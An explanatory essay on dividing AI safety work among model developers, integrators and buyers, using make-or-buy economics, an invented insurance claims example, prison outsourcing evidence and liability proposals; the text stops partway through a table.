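# Who is responsible for safety when organizations buy AI systems instead of building them

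## Who builds, assembles and uses a bought AI system, and what safety work they divide

Most organizations that use artificial intelligence (AI) get their systems from someone else instead of building them. They buy a finished product, pay for access to a model that another company runs, or find that software they already use has gained an AI feature. The company that trained the model does part of the work of making the system safe, the firm that turned the model into a product does another part, and the buyer is supposed to do the rest.

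An AI model is software that has learned from large amounts of data to recognize patterns, make predictions or generate text and images. An AI system is the whole tool that people use, with its screens, rules, safeguards and connections to other software. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a policy paper from the software trade association BSA, compares the model to an engine and the system to a car. The comparison is fair, except that a model's developer may be able to alter or withdraw the model after the system has been sold, which an engine maker can rarely do with an engine.

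### Developer, integrator, deployer

The developer trains the model and controls its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The integrator builds a product or service on a model it did not train. The deployer uses the system in its own work or with its customers, and is usually the buyer. In one of BSA's examples, a developer creates a model that summarizes text, an integrator builds it into document-management software, and a deployer uses that software to ask questions about its business documents. The names for these roles vary. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the integrator the "deployer" and the buyer the "user", and the EU's AI Act uses "provider" where others use "developer".

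According to BSA, each party sees a different part of the system. The developer knows how it made the model but generally doesn't know what other companies do with it. The integrator knows what it changed but has little direct view of the original training or the later use. The deployer knows the use and hears the complaints but typically has no direct insight into the training. BSA speaks for sellers, who gain if each company's duties are limited to its own role. Reed and colleagues, legal researchers working with Microsoft funding, describe the same split and conclude that nobody in the chain has a complete picture. They add that the middle firms are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although these firms adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. The last party in their chain is the "recipient", a person who experiences the result but had no part in producing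 it.

One organization can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which extracted a network of about 9,700 organizations from more than 13,000 public documents, describes OpenAI as a research lab, a model supplier and the deployer of a chatbot. (The search started from 36 large model providers, so the network includes few private deals or ordinary buyers.) Smaller companies can hold several roles too. The 2026 edition of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text. One of its cases is Dayos, which supplies an agent platform to other businesses and is also a deployer, because it replaced its own IT ticketing software with an agent built on that platform for its staff.

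### From building to buying

How much a buyer can do about safety depends on what it controls, most importantly the weights, the instructions (the standing text given to a model to guide its behavior inside a product), the data and the off switch. The *AI Security Scoping Matrix* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sorts uses of AI into five classes by how much the customer owns. The range below follows it but splits AWS's single class for business software with AI inside into two, because a product that an organization chose for its AI differs in practice from a feature added in an update.

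An organization that trains its own model controls all four, though a cloud company may own the machines. Few organizations can afford to train the most capable models. In the 2024 essay *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer conservatively estimated that developing a model as capable as GPT-4, which they counted among the top models of the time, would cost around $100 million.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a narrower purpose, such as summarizing patient records in the style that doctors expect. The organization doing it chooses the new data and writes the instructions, while the original training data remains the developer's responsibility. If anyone can download the model's weights, the fine-tuner has its own copy, which it can shut down itself, and the developer has little control afterwards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance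 of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that permissive licenses grant broad rights to use and modify the model and leave little legal room for restrictions. If the fine-tuning happens on the supplier's computers, the weights usually stay there, and the supplier can shut the model down. In both cases, somebody has to check that the extra training has not made the model more dangerous or more biased. Hacker and colleagues expect the organization that wants to deploy the model to pay for that check, and they worry that the cost could deter smaller firms.

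A company can also build on an unmodified model through an API, a programming interface that sends requests to a model on the supplier's computers. The builder writes the instructions and decides which business data goes into each request. The builder is also responsible for controlling access to that data, because models have no built-in record of who is allowed to see it. AWS advises builders to apply access limits before the data reaches the model. The developer keeps the weights. Either party can shut the system off, the builder by no longer sending requests or the developer by no longer answering them.

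Developers have used their power to withdraw models from companies that build on them. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 28, 2026) announced that the company would wind down the supply of its models to Cursor, a coding tool. OpenAI said it was not confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of use. It proposed a shutoff date of November 12, eleven weeks away, which was the longest notice the contract provided for. In June 2025, according to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic had withdrawn most access to its Claude models from Windsurf, another coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf.

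With a finished product, the vendor also writes the instructions. The buyer decides what data to load, adjusts the settings the vendor exposes, and can stop using the product. If the vendor is an integrator, another company holds the model's weights, and the buyer may have no contract with it. Programmers who used OpenAI's models inside Cursor were in that position. When OpenAI decided to end an agreement they had no part in, it acknowledged that the decision would affect them most.

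Buyers have the least control when a vendor adds an AI feature to software they already own. Enterprise vendors such as Salesforce and SAP have built models into their existing products. The vendor chooses the model, its instructions and the release date, and the software already holds the customer's data. Unless the vendor supplies a setting to disable the feature, the customer can avoid it only by giving up the whole package. A large customer can still restrict what the feature does. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, by default confines the agents in a vendor's software to that vendor's own environment. It reasons that vendors test their agents in their own environments and may not have exhaustively tested what happens when an agent interacts with another company's system. MSD has 75,000 employees and a formal review process for AI, whereas a small buyer may not know that the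 feature has been added.

### Five safety tasks

The earliest safety task is alignment training, which teaches the model to pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. It requires access to the model's weights, so it falls mostly to the developer. An integrator can add filters and instructions on top, but these are a poor substitute for some risks. *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 legal article, argues that if a model reproduces sensitive training data or generates prohibited content, a fix in the model is more reliable than overlapping safeguards from every company downstream.

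Before release, the developer should test the model, and the integrator should test the product it has built on that model. Local evaluation is a separate test of the system on the deployer's own data, in the setting where people will use it. Pre-release testing and local evaluation measure different things, so a good result in one does not remove the need for the other. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes a way for application builders to run their own safety evaluations. It warns that the proposal might shift the burden away from the developers of the most advanced models, whose own tests it is meant to complement.

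Monitoring means watching the system once it is in use and checking for changes the supplier makes. The Singapore practice of the accounting firm PwC gave this job to the internal team that built its report-drafting tool, so that end users would not have to handle model updates. Incident response means detecting a failure, stopping it, repairing it and telling those affected. One company can seldom do all of this alone. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023) observed that small firms selling to the public may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk, and need a way to pass problems back to the supplier who can fix them.

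All five tasks need information from other parties, but Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of a risk may never reach the buyer. Suppliers may withhold it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They may not know that they have created the risk. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' components interact, and appear only when the buyer starts using the system. Better disclosure would help with confidentiality but would do little for interaction risks, because there is nothing to disclose until the components are running together. For those risks, the buyer depends on local evaluation and monitoring, the two tasks closest to the buyer.

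### Four senses of responsibility

Arguments about who is "responsible" for a bought system often go wrong because the word has several meanings. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, build on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. They separate role responsibility (the duties that come with a position), causal responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. For a purchase, four questions in the same spirit are more useful:

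- Who has the task?
- Who is able to do it, with the access, information and skill it takes?
- Who is legally liable if it goes undone?
- Who bears the cost?

Having the task is what Hart calls role responsibility. Ryan and colleagues' method covers ability through the resources they attach to each task. Cost is listed separately from liability because the liable party may not be the one who bears the cost. A court may find the deployer liable, for example, while an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses, requires the vendor to pay. If a customer is harmed by a wrong decision and never complains, the customer bears the cost and no liable party pays anything.

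Mismatches between who is responsible for safety work and who has the means to do it are most common when an AI system is bought, and BSA and IMDA propose competing remedies. BSA wants lawmakers to give each company only the obligations that its information and position let it carry out. IMDA leaves deployers accountable for what their agents do, though it acknowledges that agents from outside suppliers can be hard to observe and control. It tells deployers to demand disclosures, logs and security controls, and to look for an alternative, build in-house or narrow the use if these are missing.

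BSA's rule works well when one party has everything a task requires. When the means are split among several companies, nobody clearly qualifies for the duty. IMDA's rule gives every task an owner, but it assumes the buyer can see what is missing and has the bargaining power to get it. Reed and colleagues take a middle position, at least for regulated businesses, in which the user stays primarily responsible and regulators also look at what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented.

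If safety work is divided badly, the operator can become what Ryan and colleagues call a "liability sink", a person who absorbs the blame for outputs that he or she did not create and may not understand.

### An insurer buys a claims assistant

In an invented example, a regional insurer that handles 40,000 home-insurance claims a year buys a claims assistant from a software firm. The assistant reads each file, summarizes it and recommends payment, refusal or a closer look, and a human adjuster signs off. The software firm wrote the assistant's instructions and runs it through an API on a third company's model. The insurer has never dealt with that third company. The contract makes the software firm responsible for maintaining the product, and the insurer responsible for checking it on the insurer's own claims and overseeing its recommendations. In the table, "GAP" marks a party that has a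 duty but lacks some of the means to carry it out.

| Task | Model company (developer) | Software firm (integrator) | Insurer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Has the duty and holds the weights | No duty; can add instructions and filters | No duty, no means |
| Testing before release | Has the duty for the model, and the means | GAP: must test the assistant, but cannot inspect the model's training and has few real claims | No duty; reads the firm's summary |
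| Local evaluation | No duty; does not know the insurer is a user | No duty; has the instructions and test tools, lacks the insurer's past decisions | GAP: has the claims, but cannot see the instructions or hold the model version still |
| Monitoring | Watches for misuse of its API; cannot tell a right refusal from a wrong one | GAP: must watch the product, but sees logs and not the outcome of appeals | GAP: must watch decisions, but gets no notice of model changes |
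| Incident response | Must repair faults in the model, and can if somebody reports them | GAP: can change instructions or switch models, cannot retrain this one | GAP: can stop using the assistant, reopen files and tell claimants, but cannot find or repair the cause |

The model company then releases an update, and the assistant switches to it overnight. The new version applies the exclusion for gradual water damage a little more broadly. As a result, in 1 percent of all claims, the assistant recommends refusal where the old version would have recommended payment. If the adjusters follow these recommendations, they refuse 400 more households a year, or about eight out of some 770 claims a week. An adjuster would be unlikely to notice the change from their own files. If the insurer tested the new version on 200 typical old claims, it would find two bad refusals on average, and it would have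 about a 13 percent chance of finding none.

The software firm could compare the two versions on many more files, but it doesn't have the insurer's record of which refusals were correct. The model company's general tests probably wouldn't cover household policy exclusions. So the insurer has the task of catching the error, but it and the software firm each have only part of what is needed to do so. Liability depends on the law and the contract. Households bear the cost first, and those who never appeal continue to bear it. If the error becomes known, the adjusters who signed the refusals are likely to be blamed.

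The gaps would be in different places if the insurer had built more or less of the system itself. If it had built the assistant on the same API, it would have the instructions, the logs and the old claims together, so it could test a new model version before switching, for as long as the model company kept the old one running. It would need staff who know how to do that, and it still wouldn't have access to the model's weights. If the assistant had instead arrived as an update to claims software the insurer already used, the insurer might never have tested it, because no purchase would have prompted a test.

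## What make-or-buy theory predicts about safety

The insurer's choice to buy its claims assistant rather than build one was a make-or-buy decision. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1930s, mostly for factories, sales forces and public services. They began with cost and later studied why a buyer can get lower quality than it wanted and have no remedy, a problem closer to safety. None of them was writing about AI, so any prediction introduced with "applied to AI" is an extension of their reasoning that they neither made nor tested.

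### Transaction costs and hold-up

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms exist because using the market costs something. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Without those costs, a manufacturer could buy every part and every hour of work on the market and would not need employees. An employer replaces the series of contracts with a single one, in which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. Managing people has costs too, and they rise as a firm grows. A firm therefore expands until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as buying on the open market or leaving the work to another firm.

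Coase also observed that the longer a contract runs, the harder it is for the buyer to say in advance what it will want the supplier to do, so the contract describes the service in general terms and leaves the details for later. He thought this mattered more for services than for commodities, whose main features the parties can settle at the start. A model reached through an API is closer to a service, because the supplier keeps running and changing it. Coase's argument implies that AI contracts will deal better with testing before release, which both sides can describe when they sign, than with monitoring and incident response, which depend on unforeseen events. An employer can give staff instructions as such details come up, but a software customer has to ask the vendor, which may refuse or charge for the work.

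Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, described transactions by how uncertain they are, how often they recur and how much the parties must invest in things that are useful only in dealing with each other. He thought these investments were probably the most important of the three and the least understood. Unspecialized goods pose few hazards, because a dissatisfied buyer can find another seller and the seller another buyer. But once one side has made a relationship-specific investment, ending the relationship would destroy part of that investment's value, so the other side can demand better terms, which economists call hold-up.

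Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurer spends $70,000 on tests and staff training designed around one firm's claims assistant. The work is worth $100,000 to the insurer if it keeps that assistant but only $20,000 if it switches to another. When the contract comes up for renewal, the insurer has already spent the money, so the software firm can raise its price. The two companies then bargain over the $80,000 in value that would be lost if the insurer switched. If they split it equally, the insurer ends up with $60,000, which is $10,000 less than it spent. An insurer that expects this won't do the work, even though it would have produced a net gain of $30,000. If the work were worth $90,000 with any other assistant, the insurer would end up with $95,000 after the same bargaining, which is more than it spent.

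Hold-up implies that AI buyers will spend too little on safety work that fits only one supplier's product. Tests written around one product's screens and instructions lose much of their value when the buyer switches suppliers, whereas old claims labeled with the correct decision remain useful. The vendor also has less reason to test its product on one customer's unusual policy exclusions, because that customer could refuse to pay extra once the testing was finished. The more a careful buyer adapts its procedures to a system's particular weaknesses, the more it depends on that system's supplier.

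In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) argued that market contracts usually work well when the assets are generic, and that in-house production gains the advantage as buyer and supplier come to depend on each other. He also acknowledged that someone can always find a transaction cost to explain an arrangement after the fact, so a cost counts only if it differs between buying and building. For example, even if testing a purchased AI claims assistant is very expensive, that is a reason to build one only if testing the in-house version would be cheaper.

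Williamson listed two alternatives to building when a contract is risky. The buyer can give up the transaction, or keep buying under a contract with added safeguards, such as an arbitrator who can settle matters the contract left open. In an AI contract, that role might go to an independent tester whose verdict on a disputed model update both sides agree in advance to accept.

### Who decides what the contract leaves open

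Hold-up explains why a purchase can go badly, but not why the same work would go better in-house. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) pointed out that when a company buys its supplier, the supplier's self-interested owner becomes a self-interested employee. Earlier writers had not explained why the employee would behave any better.

Grossman and Hart's own explanation starts from two kinds of contractual right. Specific rights are those listed in the contract. Residual control rights cover everything else, and they belong to whoever owns the asset. If a publisher orders a fixed number of copies and the book then sells unexpectedly well, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more. Their longer example is a power plant built beside a coal mine. The plant's boiler works badly with impure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to write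 a contract clause for each. Suppose the problem turns out to be ash. If the power company owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig from a deposit with less ash. If the mining company owns the plant, it can have the boiler modified.

In their formal model, each of two managers first makes an investment that no contract can specify. Later it becomes clear which decisions matter, and the owner of each asset has the right to make them. The managers can still bargain, and because they have the same information and bargaining is free, they always reach the efficient decision and split the gain equally. But their earlier investments are inefficient. What each manager receives depends partly on what would happen if the talks failed, so in choosing how much to invest he gives half the weight to an outcome that never occurs. In the main case, a party that controls both assets invests too much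 and the other invests too little, while separate ownership leads both to invest moderately. Integration therefore shifts the bad incentives without removing them, so control should go to the party whose investment matters most.

Grossman and Hart checked this against the insurance business, where either the company or the sales agent may own the list of clients. Car and home policies come up for renewal often, and whether the client stays depends a good deal on the agent's service, so the theory predicts that the agent should own the list. Life insurance customers switch less. Agents who owned their lists generated about 65 percent of premiums in property and casualty insurance but about 12 percent in life insurance. This pattern fits the theory, but the products also differ in other ways, and the comparison concerns sales effort, not safety.

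For AI, the theory predicts that whoever holds the weights will decide everything about the model that the contract does not mention, including when a new version replaces the old one and how long the old one stays available. The overnight update to the claims assistant was one such decision. The theory also predicts that buyers without this control will invest too little in local evaluation, because a single update can make the results outdated.

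A buyer can recover part of this control without owning anything. The power company could have bought the specific right to choose where the miners dig, and an insurer can ask for advance notice of model changes or the right to stay on an older version. Grossman and Hart accept that such clauses make sense for any one right, but argue that a long list of them is expensive to write and covers only the dangers somebody has thought of.

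They also doubted that ownership by itself gives anyone better information. In their model, any audit that an owner can order of a subsidiary is also possible when the subsidiary is a separate company. They concede in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be residual, in which case access to information would depend on ownership. AI buyers who can name the inspections they need in advance, such as access to logs or a test before each update, can contract for them and have less reason to build. But if the useful inspection is one that nobody thinks of until after a strange failure, such as a search of the training data for a particular kind of document, the developer decides whether it happens.

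Control is also worth little to an owner who can't use it. Grossman and Hart give the example of a client who buys a law firm with a single lawyer. The client may be no better able than before to get a special service from the lawyer, because the skill belongs to the lawyer. Similarly, a buyer that downloads an open model gains every residual right over its copy, but if it has no one who can retrain the model, it mainly gains the power to keep the model unchanged. That power would still be valuable to an insurer worried about overnight updates.

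### When buyers can measure only part of the work

For simplicity, Grossman and Hart assumed that the parties could write nothing about later performance into the contract. Real buyers can measure some things, such as speed and price. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that paying for what one can measure may leave the buyer worse off. It opens with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect such pay to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to drop what the tests do not cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking, so they prefer a fixed wage.

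The best reward follows a simple rule if there are two tasks, the buyer can measure the first without error, and it cannot measure the second at all:

reward per unit of measured work = B₁ − s × B₂

B₁ is the value to the buyer of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and s is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose an extra unit of speed is worth 10 and an extra unit of care is worth 15. If each unit of speed displaces half a unit of care, the buyer should pay 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 for speed, a quarter of its value. If speed displaces care one for one, the result is −5, and the buyer should offer no bonus for speed. Any error in measuring speed shrinks a positive reward further. If the two kinds of work help each other, s is negative and the buyer should pay more.

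Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely put a bonus for finishing on time into a remodeling contract, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder with such a bonus would hurry and might neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't measure well. Commercial construction contracts often do have deadline incentives, because commercial buildings are more standardized and the buyer can specify and check their quality separately.

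Applied to AI, the model predicts that if a buyer rewards a vendor for benchmark scores, response times or the share of claims processed without human help, the vendor will do less of the safety work that the buyer can't measure, such as making sure the system handles unusual claims soundly. Choosing a supplier by its published score creates the same pressure as paying a bonus for that score. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her class the answers to statewide tests in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. A developer that trains an AI system on the test questions gets a similarly uninformative score.

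They propose that an employer with two equally able workers give the tasks that are easy to measure to one and the rest to the other, then pay the first for results and use weaker incentives for the second. They also propose making just one person responsible for each task. For AI, the first proposal would mean not assigning local evaluation to a claims manager whose bonus depends on how many files the department closes. The second is harder to follow because the parties to an AI purchase are not equally able. In the insurer's case, neither company could have monitored the assistant properly alone.

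In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an independent contractor owns its assets and keeps any increase in their value, so it will neglect current output unless it is strongly rewarded for it. An employee can work for a flat wage and divide time as the employer asks. Employment therefore tends to work better when measurement is poor. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies that used their own sales staff in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of in-house staff was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. Apart from confidential information, relationship-specific factors such as specialized training were not statistically significant. That result counts somewhat against Williamson's emphasis on specific investments, at least for sales work.

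Make-or-buy theory suggests that AI buyers should keep in-house the safety work whose results are hardest to score, and should worry less about outsourcing work with a clear pass or fail. The exception for confidential information also favors keeping local evaluation in-house, because it usually requires the buyer's most sensitive records.

### Cost cuts that the contract does not forbid

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) combines control and quality in one model to examine when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should hire a company. Whoever runs the service can work to cut its cost, which also lowers its quality, or work to improve its quality. The contract is too vague for either change to breach it. Both parties can see how quality has changed, but neither can prove it to a court, so they cannot enforce a promise about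 it. Economists call this non-contractible quality.

A contractor controls the facility, so it can cut costs without asking anyone. To be paid for an improvement, it has to negotiate a new deal with the government, and the model assumes that the two split the value equally. A public employee needs permission both to cut costs and to make improvements. The employee is also partly replaceable, because the government could carry out some of the idea with someone else in the job. The employee therefore bargains over only the fraction of the gain that depends on them, λ, and receives half of that fraction, λ/2.

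The table gives the point at which each party stops adding effort. One more unit of effort always costs 1. The saving it brings is c′, the damage to quality is b′ and the value of the improvement is β′.

| | Stops cutting costs when | Stops improving quality when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both parties together | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Contractor | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| In-house employee | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

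The contractor ignores the damage to quality, b′, when deciding how much to cut costs, and so always cuts too much. Both providers put too little effort into improvement, but the employee puts in less than the contractor unless λ is 1. Buying is therefore always cheaper than providing the service in-house in this model, but the quality may be higher or lower.

An example shows how the two effects compete. Suppose a vendor can switch to a model that costs 10 less. The switch takes effort worth 2 and does damage of 15 that the contract doesn't cover. The vendor can also make an improvement that is worth 20 to the buyer and takes effort worth 8. For the in-house employee, λ is one half, so the employee gets a quarter of any gain.

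| | Vendor | In-house team |
|---|---|---|
| Cost cut: what the provider or owner sees | Saves 10 for effort of 2, so makes the cut | Saves 10 but suffers damage of 15, so the owner refuses |
| Cost cut: net result | 10 − 2 − 15 = −7 | 0 |
| Improvement: what the provider sees | Gets 10 for effort of 8, so makes it | Gets 5 for effort of 8, so does not |
| Improvement: net result | 20 − 8 = 12 | 0 |
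| Total | 5 | 0 |
| Total if the damage is 25 | −5 | 0 |

Buying wins by 5 when the damage is 15 and loses by 5 when it is 25. The two options are equal at 20. (The paper's formal assumptions exclude cuts that do more damage than they save, although Hart and colleagues say that the case is easy to analyze.)

The result depends on the employee's share. If the in-house engineer is irreplaceable, λ is 1 and the engineer gets half the value of the improvement, the same as a vendor. The in-house team then makes the improvement and still refuses the cut, so it wins by 12 to 5. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* disputes the assumption that government managers are easier to replace than private ones. It proposes instead that they have weak incentives because they lack control rights, which makes it rational for the government to be more lenient about their budgets.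 A company deciding whether to build should likewise ask whether its own engineers are easy to replace before assuming they get a quarter share.

Applied to AI, the 1997 model predicts that vendors will cut costs in ways that lower safety and that the contract does not cover. A vendor might move customers to a smaller AI model, test updates less thoroughly or employ fewer people to review incident reports, and still meet every promise about uptime and speed. The 1997 model also predicts that vendors will introduce more improvements than in-house teams would, including safety improvements that customers can recognize and will pay for.

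Two of the model's assumptions make building look better than AI buyers should expect it to be. The first is that an in-house owner can see the damage from the harmful cut and therefore refuses it. The insurer did not notice eight extra refusals a week, and it might also have missed them if its own engineers had changed the AI model. Building protects an organization from damage that it can see but can't prove. Whether it builds or buys, it still needs local evaluation to catch damage that nobody has looked for.

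Second, the model's government cares about everyone affected except the provider, but a private buyer may not. Suppose the insurer bears only 1 of the 15 in damage and policyholders bear the other 14. An in-house cut now brings the insurer and its employee a joint gain of 9. The employee's quarter, 2.25, exceeds the effort of 2, so the in-house team makes the same harmful cut as the vendor. Moving the work in-house then does nothing for policyholders, and any protection has to come from liability or regulation.

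### The case for buying

Coase pointed out that people with better knowledge can profit by selling it instead of running a business themselves. Every company already buys the services of many advisers. A developer whose staff work on alignment all year will probably be better at it than an insurer with two engineers.

The 1997 model has a single buyer, so it leaves out a supplier's biggest advantage, that its safety work can serve many customers. Suppose an improvement costs 400 and is worth 20 to each of 100 customers. No customer would spend 400 to gain 20. A vendor that collects half the value from each customer receives 1,000, so it makes the improvement, and the vendor and customers together gain a net 1,600. The vendor's harmful cost cuts also reach all 100 customers, but if the cut still saves 10 per customer, the damage would have to exceed about 26 per customer before buying became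 the worse choice, compared with 20 in the single-customer example.

Competition also helps if buyers can judge what they are getting. Hart and colleagues show that when customers can assess quality and choose among perfectly competitive suppliers, a supplier gets a lower price for any loss of quality and a higher price for any gain, so its incentives are exactly right. Good contracts can have a similar effect. Hart and colleagues favor private companies for developing weapons, because new designs are valuable and a government can require the weapons to meet well-defined performance tests. They also suggest that in most cases private provision may lead to both lower costs and higher quality.

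In the first numerical example, a test that let the buyer prove the damage in court and make the vendor pay for it would stop the harmful cut. The total from buying would rise from 5 to 12, so the buyer should be willing to spend up to 7 on the test. With damage of 25, the test is worth 12, because it makes buying better than building. Local evaluation can therefore be part of the case for buying, if its results are good enough to enforce a contract.

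The case weakens when customers can't recognize quality, because they won't pay for improvements they don't notice. If the 100 customers notice only a tenth of the improvement's value, the vendor collects 100 and will not spend 400. Hart and colleagues raise a similar problem with hospitals, where patients often can't tell whether care has been withheld to save money and so are slow to leave a bad hospital. Medical innovation is also very valuable, and bad cost cuts are very harmful. Hart and colleagues concluded that their model was too simple to settle who should own hospitals.

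Alignment training looks more like medicine than like weapons development. It needs expensive specialists and benefits from scale, but customers can rarely judge it directly. Local evaluation gains much less from scale because every buyer's data and decisions are different. Together, the theories favor buying alignment training and pre-release testing, and keeping local evaluation under the buyer's control. Monitoring falls in between, because a vendor can watch for faults common to all its customers, but only the buyer can tell whether a particular refusal was right.

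### Evidence from outsourced prisons

The main application in the 1997 paper is prisons, which offer some evidence on whether outsourcing harms safety. Private prisons in the United States were perhaps 10 percent cheaper per prisoner than public ones. Labor made up about two-thirds of the cost, and public guards earned roughly 15 percent more than private guards, so lower pay could account for nearly all the saving. Part of the pay gap was a union premium, and part reflected less qualified staff in private prisons.

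In 1995 the state of Tennessee compared one privately managed prison with two state prisons over 15 months. According to Hart and colleagues, the evaluation rated all three very good overall. But the private prison recorded 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at the state prisons, and 30 uses of force, against 4 and 6. Both counts were about three times those of the two state prisons combined.

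These numbers fit the theory, since prison contracts describe the use of force only vaguely, but they are weak evidence. The study covered three prisons, did not assign prisoners at random, and reported counts rather than rates per prisoner. The state played down the difference because the prisons may have reported incidents differently. Hart and colleagues also cite a survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico that found better quality in the private one, and they acknowledge that there was no systematic evidence on the question.

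They also describe an immigration detention center in Elizabeth, New Jersey, run by a company called ESMOR. ESMOR won the contract by bidding much less than its competitor, partly because it assumed lower wages. The contract specified what kind of workers to hire, but ESMOR was still able to hire people whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods. It simply broke the contract's training requirements, and the government agency that hired it did not do all it could to enforce them. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. This is a single case, chosen because it went badly, but it shows a failure that the formal model leaves out, because the model assumes that a buyer will enforce whatever a court can verify.

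The prison evidence supports the limited conclusion that an AI supplier can satisfy much of a detailed contract while safety suffers in the parts the contract leaves vague. For example, the American Correctional Association had 463 industry standards for adult prisons, and most required a written policy or procedure without saying what it should contain. A buyer of AI that requires its vendor to have a safety policy may likewise get a document and no change in the product.

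The size of the effect in prisons does not carry over to AI. Prisons save money mainly on guards, while an AI vendor can save on staff, computing and testing. Prisoners can't move to a competitor, but some of a vendor's customers can. Prison staff also see injuries, so even a poor reporting system will record many of them. A household that accepts a wrongful refusal of its claim leaves no comparable record, so a study that counted incidents at AI buyers could find few even where the harm was common.

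## Models of liability and safety spending along the supply chain

An insurer that bears only a small part of the harm its AI system causes policyholders has little reason to prevent the rest, whether it built the system or bought it. Liability gives it a reason by making it pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others. If several companies contributed to the system, lawmakers have to decide which of them pays, and companies that can predict that decision will adjust their safety spending to it. Economists worked out much of this for ordinary accidents decades ago. Newer models apply similar reasoning to AI supply chains, but they reach different conclusions about whether a weak safety rule can make a system less safe.

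### Deployers, developers or both

Some people would hold deployers responsible because deployers choose how a model is used. A model's mistakes do little damage when it drafts restaurant menus but can do a lot when it assesses insurance claims. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, took this position in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) quotes the think tank's view that operators make "the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society." Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports a similar argument from a discussion among companies, officials and academics in Singapore, which compared developers to universities that train people but do not answer for what their graduates do.

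The argument for holding developers liable is that they make the critical early decisions about a model and have privileged knowledge of it, as other commenters told NTIA. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Acting with AI* (2026) cites the legal scholars Vladeck and Morgan as supporters of strict or product liability, under which a victim would not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

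A third group, including BSA and many commenters in NTIA's consultation, wants each party to answer for what it controls. NTIA concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable and should pass information to each other. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of AI agents that act on a person's behalf, recommends a similar principle, although it concedes that its model does not produce a unique liability rule. Under its proposal, the company that provides the agent would answer for actions outside the agent's authorization, and the account holder would answer for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding a required warning.

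Another proposal is to hold both parties liable for the same harm instead of dividing responsibility by control. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the operators and the developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters expect liability to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

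Much of the disagreement is about how much of the final product the developer designed. The participants in Singapore compared developers with suppliers of raw materials and with makers of components. A steel mill is not usually liable for the design of a bridge, but a maker of faulty brakes may be liable for a crash. According to Norhashim, a developer looks more like the brake maker if it does significant design work and if only the developer knows about the flaws. Open models could then reduce a developer's liability, because buyers can inspect them. That seems too generous to developers, since many buyers lack the staff to find the flaws.

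### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the total cost of accidents and their prevention. The party that can prevent a harm most cheaply is the cheapest cost avoider, and making it pay for the harm leads it to take the cheapest precaution.

For example, suppose wrongful claim refusals would cost households 100. The developer could prevent them by retraining its model for 30, and the insurer could prevent them by testing each update for 10. If the insurer is liable, it spends 10. If the developer is liable, it spends 30 and wastes 20, unless it can pay the insurer to run the tests. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, expect developers and deployers to make such deals, because both are usually companies that can negotiate over risk. That is less plausible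 for small buyers. Norhashim describes deployers who face take-it-or-leave-it terms because they have few developers to choose from, and some buyers have no contract with the developer.

The cheapest cost avoider also depends on the harm. A developer can probably stop a model from reciting private training data at a lower cost than thousands of deployers could. A deployer can avoid using a general chatbot to set medication doses more cheaply than the developer can prevent that use. Calabresi's idea therefore supports holding each party responsible for what it controls, as long as a single party can deal with each harm.

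Preventing many harms requires precautions from two parties. In the next example, which again uses invented numbers, the developer's precaution costs 25 and the deployer's costs 15.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
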